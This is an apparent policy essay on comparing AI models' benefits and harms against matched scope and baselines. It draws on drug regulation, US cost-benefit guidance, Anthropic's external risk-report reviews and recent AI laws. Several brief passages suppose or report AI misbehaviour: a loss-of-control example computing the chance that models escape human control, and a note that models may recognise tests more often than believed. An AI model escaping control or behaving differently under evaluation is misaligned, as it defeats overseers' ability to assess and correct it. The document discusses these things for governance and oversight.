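All three repairs can fail if the company measures benefits and risks against different baselines. Suppose that, without Heron, the world's AI models produce 992 units of benefit and 390 units of harm a year, and that Heron would raise the totals to 1,000 and 400. Its developer writes that AI brings enormous benefits and that Heron adds very little risk. This compares 1,000 units of benefit with 10 of harm, for an apparent net benefit of 990, but Heron would add only 8 units of benefit.

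But the developer has compared the benefit with a world without AI and the harm with a world without Heron. If it uses the world without Heron for both, the benefit is 8 and the harm is 10, so the release is slightly harmful overall, even though AI as a whole would still do far more good than harm.

A critic can make the opposite mistake by comparing all 400 units of harm with Heron's 8 units of benefit, a test that almost no model could pass.

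Suppose a rival is about to launch an equally useful model. Heron's users would lose nothing if its developer didn't release it, so Heron adds no benefit. The harm Heron adds depends on how much harm the rival's model would cause.

| Comparison | Benefit counted | Harm counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI's benefit against Heron's added harm | 1,000 | 10 | +990 |
| Heron's added benefit against its added harm | 8 | 10 | −2 |
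| A rival would bring the same benefit and the same harm | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A rival would bring the same benefit, and Heron's harm comes on top | 0 | 10 | −10 |
| A rival would bring the same benefit with weaker safeguards, and Heron takes its users | 0 | −5 | +5 |

Companies often argue that somebody else would build the technology anyway. This can be a reason against releasing a model if its benefits duplicate those of a rival's model while its harms add to the rival's. A pharmacist who already has one good assistant gains little from a second, but an attacker refused by one model can try the other. The same argument supports release if Heron is safer and draws people away from a more dangerous product. A company that makes this argument therefore has to show how users would behave, as well as what its rival is building.

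If the rival is six months behind, Heron deserves credit for half a year of benefit, or 4 of its 8 units, and blame for only half a year of ordinary harms such as bad advice. But the harm from a pandemic that began during those six months would continue after the rival's model arrived.

### When rivals' models become the baseline

Companies already use this kind of baseline for risks. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a GovAI policy brief by Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), identified six companies whose frameworks explicitly or implicitly compared their models' risks with those of competitors: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Under such a framework, a company might relax its safeguards after a rival released an equally capable model with weaker ones. Anthropic and Meta have since rewritten their frameworks.

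Williams and colleagues accept marginal risk in general but object to using a competitor as the baseline. An aviation company would be unlikely to persuade a regulator to relax its safety measures by pointing out that a rival had killed more people. Marginal risk is easier to measure than absolute risk, and European transport rules use a version of it when they require a new system to be at least as safe as existing ones.

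Anthropic and OpenAI justified the practice by arguing that stricter safeguards achieve little once a comparable model is available without them. To rely on this argument, a company has to know that the rival's model is as capable as its own, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully raise total risk. None of this is easy to establish. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it had not yet determined whether the model had crossed a threshold, and it would presumably know less about a rival's model.

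Whether total risk stays level also depends on the harm:

- For a biological attack, the attacker has to know about the riskier model and be able to switch to it easily. The two models also must not be more useful together than apart. Williams and colleagues think this last condition is unlikely to hold, since one model may be strong where the other is weak.
- Harms such as bad health advice or encouragement of suicide grow with the number of people exposed. A second careless company adds its own users to the total.
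- Loss of control can accumulate in the same way. If each model has an independent 1 per cent chance of escaping human control, two models bring the chance of at least one escape to almost 2 per cent and ten bring it to about 9.6 per cent. Several escaped models might also make one another more dangerous.

Even accurate assessments could lead to a bad result. One careless company could cause standards to fall rapidly, or what the Frontier Model Forum calls "risk creep" could set in across many companies. Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker who worked at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal disease. Each mine owner could claim that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but some courts would still hold each of them liable.

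The asbestos problem affects benefits too. If ten companies could each supply the same medical assistant, none of them adds much by itself, although together they provide all of its value. Marginal accounting then understates each company's contribution to benefits as well as harms. A company that uses it should therefore also publish the total benefits and harms for the whole industry. Those totals cannot settle whether to release one model, but they would show the combined effects that separate company assessments miss.

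Weighing benefits can also add to the competitive pressure to lower safeguards. Williams and colleagues warned that Meta's 2025 promise to consider benefits might lead it to accept weaker safeguards, which other companies could then cite as a reason to weaken theirs. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework similarly let the company adjust its recommended security if a model was not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security, or if the benefits of releasing the model's weights, which would let anyone run it independently, outweighed the risks. The provision sets no baseline for those benefits, as it does for capability, so it leaves room for the same error as the 990-unit sum.

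### What drug regulators compare

Drug regulators have weighed benefits against harms for decades. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a drug for the uses on its label and must judge its benefits and risks for those same uses. Because every drug can have side effects, the FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023) treats a drug as safe only if its benefits outweigh its risks for the intended patients.

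FDA reviewers describe the disease and the existing treatments, then the drug's benefits, then its risks and how doctors could manage them. For each, they record the evidence and the uncertainties. They also consider timing, for instance when side effects appear within days but benefits take years. A comparison can therefore be fair even when benefits and risks differ in scope, as long as reviewers state the differences and take them into account.

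FDA uses versions of two of the repairs. If a drug does more harm than good across all patients, FDA can approve it only for a group in which the balance is better, such as people with severe disease. This narrows the scope of both the benefit and the risk. For some drugs, FDA also considers effects on people other than the patient, including transmission for infectious disease treatments, and accidental use or misuse for controlled drugs. In its 2019 opioid guidance, FDA counts addiction and overdose "for both patients and others". According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, those others include members of a patient's household. FDA's *Opioid Analgesic Drugs* (2026) still lists the guidance as a draft.

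Requiring benefits and risks to cover exactly the same people would count against considering an opioid's harms to others, since most of its benefit goes to the patient. A better rule is to include both benefits and harms wherever they plausibly occur. Heron's developer counts the benefits of cheaper legal help to small firms, so it should also count the effects on people who work for law firms.

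The FDA compromises on baselines. It tolerates less risk when safer treatments exist, but RAPS reports that a new opioid does not have to be better than existing drugs to win approval. An AI developer could adopt the same compromise for both benefits and risks.

The comparison with drugs doesn't fit a general-purpose model, which has no single labelled use. People will use Heron for contract law, dating advice and, if its safeguards fail, perhaps weapons research, so there is no intended population in which to measure the balance of benefits and risks. The FDA also requires substantial evidence that a drug works, and the agency makes the decision instead of the manufacturer. The comparison works best for a specialised product, such as a version of Heron for pharmacists, because a developer could measure its benefits and harms in one trial.

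### How governments count side effects

Government cost-benefit analysis is closer in breadth to the claims that AI companies make. US agencies follow Circular A-4, guidance from the White House budget office. As *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* explains, the office revised the guidance in 2023, then withdrew the revision in February 2025 and restored the 2003 version. Under that version, agencies should count important "ancillary benefits" as well as "countervailing risks", and hold both to the same standard of evidence. For example, stricter fuel-economy rules for light trucks might reduce pollution from refineries but make the trucks less safe in a crash, and an agency that counted only one of these effects would bias its result.

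The 2023 draft replaced both terms with "additional benefits and costs", on the ground that the distinction between direct and indirect effects had no analytical importance. Richard Revesz, the official in charge, had criticised one-sided counting of side effects in earlier work with Rascoff. CEI, a free-market advocacy group, objected that the change was substantive and that the two kinds of effect were fundamentally different. They may well differ in law, since Congress gives an agency power for a particular purpose. But an injury is just as harmful to a person when it is a side effect, so the legal difference is a weak reason to leave it out of a total.

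Good guidance does not guarantee that agencies will treat benefits and costs evenly. In *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* (The Regulatory Review, 2025), Stuart Shapiro, a former White House regulatory analyst, describes an October 2025 memo from the office that reviews federal rules. It lets agencies leave some benefits of deregulation unquantified, including "increases in the scope of private freedom". An earlier policy went further and gave agencies a budget for regulatory costs that ignored benefits. Farber (2026), in *Regulatory Blind Spots*, likewise accuses the Trump administration's agencies of overlooking key benefits of the rules they are repealing. If agencies with decades of practice and published instructions still disagree about what to include, a checklist alone is unlikely to make AI companies do better.

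Shapiro's history is also relevant to harms that AI companies call unmeasurable. Opponents of cost-benefit analysis once thought it inevitably favoured weaker regulation, but it increasingly supported stricter rules because economists became better at measuring health and environmental benefits. The effects economists can measure today are therefore a poor guide to which effects are large.

Two differences limit the precedent. An agency is supposed to act for the public, while an AI company collects revenue from a release and bears only part of the harm. Agencies also have long records that AI developers lack. Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to safety decisions under this much uncertainty. One alternative, which planners use for climate and disaster risks, is to test a choice against many possible futures. Heron's developer could ask whether release would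 still look wise if its safeguards failed or layoffs were ten times higher than expected, without claiming to know how likely either was.

### Equal scope does not mean equal weight

It is reasonable to give a permanent catastrophe more weight than an equally large benefit, and doing so is compatible with matching scope. Suppose a release would certainly bring a benefit of 150 units but carry a 1-in-1,000 chance of permanently losing 100,000. The expected loss is 100, so the release passes. A company that counts permanent losses double would put the loss at 200 and hold the model back. Both calculations include the same effects, and readers can see that they differ only in the weight given to permanent losses.

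A company that omits a harm gives it a weight of zero without having to defend that weight. The company can argue that fraud matters much less than a pandemic, but it would have a hard time arguing that fraud doesn't matter at all.

The extra weight given to a permanent loss should also be the same whether it falls under benefits or risks. Delay usually only postpones a benefit, but a patient who dies while waiting for a treatment has suffered a permanent loss. A company that counts permanent losses double has to do so for that patient as well as for the victims of an attack.

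As with average living standards, a total may not show who loses. Suppose Heron saves a million customers $100 each and costs 1,000 workers $60,000 each. Customers gain $100 million and workers lose $60 million, so release has a net benefit of $40 million on a full count, but the workers may still have a serious complaint. Drug approval mostly avoids this problem because the patient who takes the risk also gets the benefit. With AI, the person harmed may never have used the product or agreed to the risk.

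Matching scope includes both groups in the comparison but doesn't settle what is fair between them. A company could list gains and losses by group, so readers could at least see any unfairness. It could also give more weight to losses among poorer people. The 2023 version of Circular A-4 allowed agencies to use such weights. People disagree about the right weights, and a company with a product to sell is badly placed to choose them for everyone else.

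The hardest objection to matching scope concerns benefits and risks that nobody can measure. Leaving them all out would give both sides the same scope, but it could bias the comparison. If a developer omits 500 units of scientific progress and 50 units of lost trust, the comparison is heavily biased against release. If the numbers were reversed, it would be biased in favour of release. Matching scope removes one source of error, but the result can still be far from the truth.

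Under the restored Circular A-4, an agency that can't estimate an effect can work out how large it would have to be to change the decision. In the earlier example of 100 units of benefit and 30 of assessed risk, the missing harms would have to exceed 70 before total risk outweighed the benefit. A reader may be unable to say whether lost trust amounts to 12 units or 25 but still be fairly confident that it is below 70. If even that judgement is impossible, the company has no basis for claiming that benefits outweigh risks, though it may still be able to show that its safeguards meet a fixed standard.

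## How reviewers could require matching scope

Outside reviewers of Anthropic's risk reports can already dispute how the company weighs benefits against risks, though none appears to have done so. Regulators in the EU and several American states have more power than these reviewers, but the new AI laws they enforce concern risks and hardly mention benefits. Reviewers would therefore probably have to be the first to demand matching scope, and their success would depend on what companies let them read and publish.

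### What Anthropic's policy asks of reviewers

Section 3.6.3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy lists four topics for an external review: whether the risk report has enough information to assess the identified risks, how strong its reasoning is, whether the reviewer disagrees with any key claims, and how Anthropic could reduce the risks further. The section does not mention benefits, but the second and third topics are broad enough to include them. Every risk report must contain a risk-benefit determination, so a reviewer can reasonably treat it as a key claim and test the reasoning behind it.

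Anthropic may divide a full review among several outside organisations, but each part of the report must have at least one outside reviewer, and that would include the benefits section.

A full review is mandatory only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out so much that an outside safety researcher could not tell whether to agree with its conclusions. A model counts as "highly capable" once Anthropic has concluded that it crosses the company's threshold for automated AI research. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review in other cases, but thezvi points out that it did not do so for the August 2026 report.

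It is unclear whether the next report will meet the first condition. In November, Anthropic gave investors a finding about its expected models and overall pace, but the review rule depends on whether a particular model crosses the threshold. The Trust could settle this by requesting a review of the benefits section alone, since the policy lets it choose sections.

Reviewers can publish their objections but cannot stop a launch. Anthropic sends them the report within a week of submitting it to the board and the Trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days. By then, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have normally approved it. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider the report, which would give an objection more influence.

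### What reviewers have examined

METR has done most of the published reviews. The table shows which parts of Anthropic's reports it covered and what its reviewers saw.

| Anthropic document | Part reviewed | Material METR saw |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, summer 2025 | The report, which covers sabotage | Redacted and unredacted drafts, and other material |
| Report on Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | The report, which covers sabotage | The unredacted report and other material |
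| Risk report, February 2026 | Automated research | Additional non-public material |
| Risk report, August 2026 | Misalignment | The internal report only |
| Risk report, August 2026 | Automated research | A private version and extensive non-public data |

The first row refers to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). No published review appears to cover the benefits section of either 2026 risk report.

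METR's staff specialise in testing AI models, so they unsurprisingly concentrated on risk chapters. Anthropic's policy requires external reviewers to have significant experience with evaluations of dangerous capabilities. A health economist would be better qualified to judge whether discounts for nonprofits improve health, but might not meet that requirement. Anthropic could relax it for the benefits section, or ask an economist to work with an organisation that meets it.

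METR's criticism of the February chapter on automated research shows how a reviewer could examine benefit claims. Anthropic relied partly on a survey about how people used its model. METR thought the results provided little evidence about risk because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the framing was poor. Earlier METR research had also found that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of evidence from outside the report.

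A company that says its model saves teachers five hours a week may well be relying on a survey too. A reviewer could check that survey for the same faults, and the company would have no good reason to object, since its risk claims are already held to that standard.

### Access and independence

Reviewers' terms have improved. When Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the August misalignment chapter, Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review, although it made no redactions. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team now had access similar to an employee's, and that the company was also working with SecureBio and Accenture. Boero reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that METR has six evaluators there and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions.

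Anthropic can still remove confidential details. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the reviewers disclosed that the company had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. A similar table for benefits would help readers, because companies often treat customer data and usage figures as confidential.

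A reviewer needs little confidential information to see that a company has compared society-wide benefits with a few technical risks. Finding out whether those benefits influenced a launch is harder. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes that auditors see governance records and interview staff as well as study models. An auditor with that access could ask the people who approved a launch which benefits they discussed.

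Brundage and colleagues define an audit as independently verifying a company's safety and security claims and evaluating its practices. They want auditors to cover misuse, unintended AI behaviour, information security and "emergent social phenomena", such as addiction to AI. This is a wider range of harms than most safety frameworks assess. Benefit claims are not on the list, but auditors would also compare a company's practices with its own safety policies, which in Anthropic's case would include the risk-benefit determination.

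The proposal has four levels of assurance. The lowest represents the best of current practice, and auditors at that level still rely heavily on what the company tells them. Auditors could rule out significant deception only at the highest level, which no one can yet achieve. A scope review today could therefore show that a published comparison is lopsided, but it could not prove that the company had disclosed its real reasons.

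*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. These ties do not show that any review was wrong, and METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's evidence. But the objection about authority applies to any reviewer who depends on a company's invitation.

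Brundage and colleagues suggest several remedies, including disclosure of financial relationships, waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors, and standard terms that stop companies from choosing a lenient auditor. They also want a supervisory body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Independence might be easier to achieve for reviewers of benefits, since many health and labour economists have never worked with an AI company.

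### What the law requires

The EU's code of practice comes closest to requiring a full account of a release decision. Under Measure 7.2, a company that signs the code must give the European Commission's AI Office a detailed justification for considering a model's systemic risks acceptable. It must also describe the conditions under which that justification would fail and how it made the decision. The measure does not require the company to discuss benefits, although a company that released a model because it expected a medical breakthrough would arguably have to mention that expectation when describing the decision.

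The code is more useful for widening the range of risks that companies assess. It requires them to assess four: loss of control, cyberattack, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must also consider whether the model poses other systemic risks, and the code's examples include harm to public mental health, democratic processes and economic security. So the AI Office could question a very short list of risks without a new rule about benefits. The public might learn little from this, because the code requires companies to publish only summaries, and only where these help to assess or reduce systemic risk.

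California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk much more narrowly. A single incident must cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. It must also involve a model that helps with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. Mass layoffs and a slow loss of trust in the news would not count, however much harm they caused.

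California law requires a large developer to publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and state the model's intended uses when it releases a new frontier model, but does not require it to describe benefits. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a company manages it, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. This rule might cover "The benefits far outweigh the catastrophic risks", because that implies something about the size of the risks, but it would not cover a claim only about benefits, such as "AI will transform medicine".

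New York's RAISE Act uses much the same definition of catastrophic risk, so it adds little on this point. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, and requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois goes further on enforcement. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the state's law as the first to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

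An Illinois auditor who checks a company against its legally required framework would review benefit claims only if the framework contains them. Anthropic says it handles the specific requirements of laws such as SB 53 in documents separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI has a separate framework for California and the EU. Anthropic's risk-benefit determination is part of its voluntary policy, so an auditor might never have to look at it. A legislature could close this gap by requiring any company that publicly justifies a release by its benefits to include the risk-benefit comparison in the audited document.

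None of these AI laws requires a company to prove a benefit, but older laws on misleading statements can apply to benefit claims. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive advertising and expects advertisers to have a reasonable basis for factual claims. A company would need evidence to claim that its model helps pharmacists catch 10 per cent more errors, while a promise to transform medicine is probably too vague to enforce. This gives companies a legal reason to avoid the precise claims that reviewers need, so a new requirement should protect reasonable estimates made in good faith, as California's law does for statements about risk.

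Securities law matters more once a company sells shares to the public. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that an opinion in a registration statement can mislead investors if the company leaves out important facts about how it reached that opinion. Suppose a company told investors that its benefits clearly outweighed its risks, but acknowledged in an internal assessment that it had not examined most of the risks. Investors could cite the conflict as evidence that the opinion was misleading.

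To win such a case, the investors would have to show that the statement was misleading and important to their decision. A conflict between two documents would not be enough, partly because the documents might cover different models or dates. This body of law protects investors, so someone who lost a job to an AI model could not use it to get compensation.

### Questions for a reviewer

A reviewer could start with seven questions:

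1. Which decision is the company defending, and which benefits does it cite as reasons?
2. Who would receive each benefit, by what route, over what period, compared with what, and on what evidence?
3. What harms could reach the same people or arise through the same route, and where did the company assess them?
4. Would the company's reasons for leaving out a harm also exclude a benefit that it counted?
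5. Does the company use the same baseline for benefits and harms?
6. How large would the omitted harms have to be to change the decision?
7. Does the company's conclusion repeat the limits of its assessment?

If the company answers the first question by saying it did not rely on any benefits, the reviewer can skip the remaining questions and ask only whether the safeguards meet the company's standard.

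A reviewer often has to ask the second question before checking any facts. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too general for anyone to verify cleanly. She thinks evaluators should focus on producing better evidence, and publish enough of it for other scientists to reach their own conclusions. Her argument concerns risks, but a benefit claim like "AI will transform medicine" is also too general to test until the company specifies an outcome and a way to measure it.

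### Rewriting a vague benefit

On its web page about the policy, Anthropic writes that AI could "revolutionize healthcare". As part of an introduction, this needs no trial behind it. If the company used it to justify a release, a reviewer could ask for something closer to this invented version:

> During the first year after release, we expect pharmacists in British hospitals who use our model to catch more of the dangerous drug combinations before patients take them. In a six-month trial at eight hospitals, pharmacists caught 880 of every 1,000 dangerous combinations with our model, 860 with a rival's model and 800 with their usual software. They also mistakenly held back 30 of every 10,000 safe prescriptions with our model, 25 with the rival's and 10 with their usual software. We did not measure patients' health.

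The revised clause specifies the population, the period and the pathway, in which a pharmacist stops a dangerous prescription. It gives two baselines and the evidence for each. It also includes a harm to the same patients that the original promise leaves out.

These figures let a reader work out what the model adds. If a hospital handles 100,000 prescriptions and 1,000 contain a dangerous combination, the model would help pharmacists catch 80 more of these than the usual software would, but they would mistakenly hold back about 198 more safe prescriptions. With the model instead of the rival's, they would catch 20 more and mistakenly hold back about 50 more. Whether either change is worthwhile depends on how dangerous the combinations are and how much patients suffer from delays, which doctors could estimate.

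The new clause could help justify selling the model to British hospitals, but not releasing it to everyone. Some companies will find this frustrating, especially if they expect AI to transform medicine. They could still say so, as long as they call it a hope and do not use it to justify the release.

### A benefit argument beside the safety case

A company that wants to count benefits could set out a second argument in the same form as its safety case, with evidence for each claim and replies to the best objections. Both arguments would cover the same version of the model, the same users and the same period. For the invented hospital model, they might look like this:

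| Part | Benefit argument | Safety argument |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Pharmacists catch more dangerous combinations than with the rival's model | Patients suffer no more serious harm than with the rival's model |
| Evidence | Combinations caught in the trial | Safe prescriptions held back, and injuries reported in the trial |
| Objection | Pharmacists may have taken more care because they knew they were in a trial | The trial was too small to detect rare deaths |
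| Reply | Check a sample of prescriptions for six months after the trial | Have a doctor review urgent cases, and stop using the model if injuries rise |
| When to reassess | After a year, or when the rival's model improves | After a year, or when the company changes the model |

The objection about rare deaths is serious. If none of the 3,000 patients in a study died because of the model, the true death rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. The company would need a much larger study or another safeguard before it could claim that such deaths were extremely rare.

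The safety argument should not rely on the benefit argument. Otherwise, a company could answer a reviewer's doubts about its model's weapons safeguards by citing more benefits to hospitals. The company should compare benefits with the remaining risks only after showing that those risks are within its own limits.

Anthropic's reports show why a benefit argument needs its own statement of limitations. In the limitations section of the August report's misalignment chapter, Anthropic lists four ways its assessment could be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. The benefits section of the February report has headings for strategy, examples and a conclusion, but none for limitations. A reviewer could ask for a limitations section that covers, for instance, the chance that rivals never copy Anthropic's safety practices.

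Benefit and risk arguments can both use evidence from after a release, but only for later decisions. METR wrote that it was more confident in its conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6 because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Those weeks were a good reason to trust the model in March, but Anthropic did not have that evidence when it released the model in February. Likewise, a successful year in hospitals would be a reason to keep selling the pharmacy model, but it would not show that the original launch was justified.

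### How companies might respond

A company could avoid the requirement by deleting its benefit claims. This would be an improvement if benefits played no part in the decision, because the document would describe the decision accurately. But executives could still discuss benefits in private and approve a riskier model because of them. A reviewer with only the public document would not discover this, though an auditor with access to governance records might. Anthropic would also have to change its policy to drop the risk-benefit determination, and that change requires the board's approval and an entry in the public change log.

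Boilerplate is harder to prevent. A company could add a paragraph saying that AI may affect jobs, education and public trust, and then reach the same conclusion as before. Jaworski and Sutton found that few of the British annual reports that mentioned an AI risk discussed one in substance, which suggests that such paragraphs could become common. A reviewer can ask whether the paragraph would be equally true of any other company's model, and what finding about jobs would have delayed the launch. If the company cannot name such a finding, the reviewer should treat the harm as unassessed.

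Companies might also move their broad promises to marketing. The risk report could make only technical claims about both benefits and risks, while the launch announcement credited the model with better health and faster growth. To discourage this, reviewers could ask the company to state in the report that it did not rely on benefits described elsewhere to justify the release. Its executives could still advertise those benefits, but if they later cited them to defend the release, critics could point to the contradiction. A misleading statement might also create legal liability if it influenced investors or customers.

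The most practical objection is that reviewers already have too much to read. The August risk report runs to 186 pages, according to thezvi, and METR's team at Anthropic has six people. A company could make the problem worse by answering every question with hundreds of pages about minor benefits. Reviewers should examine only the benefits that support the decision, and the company should put its comparison on one page with references to the evidence. For February's report, that would have added only a few pages to what reviewers already read about risks.
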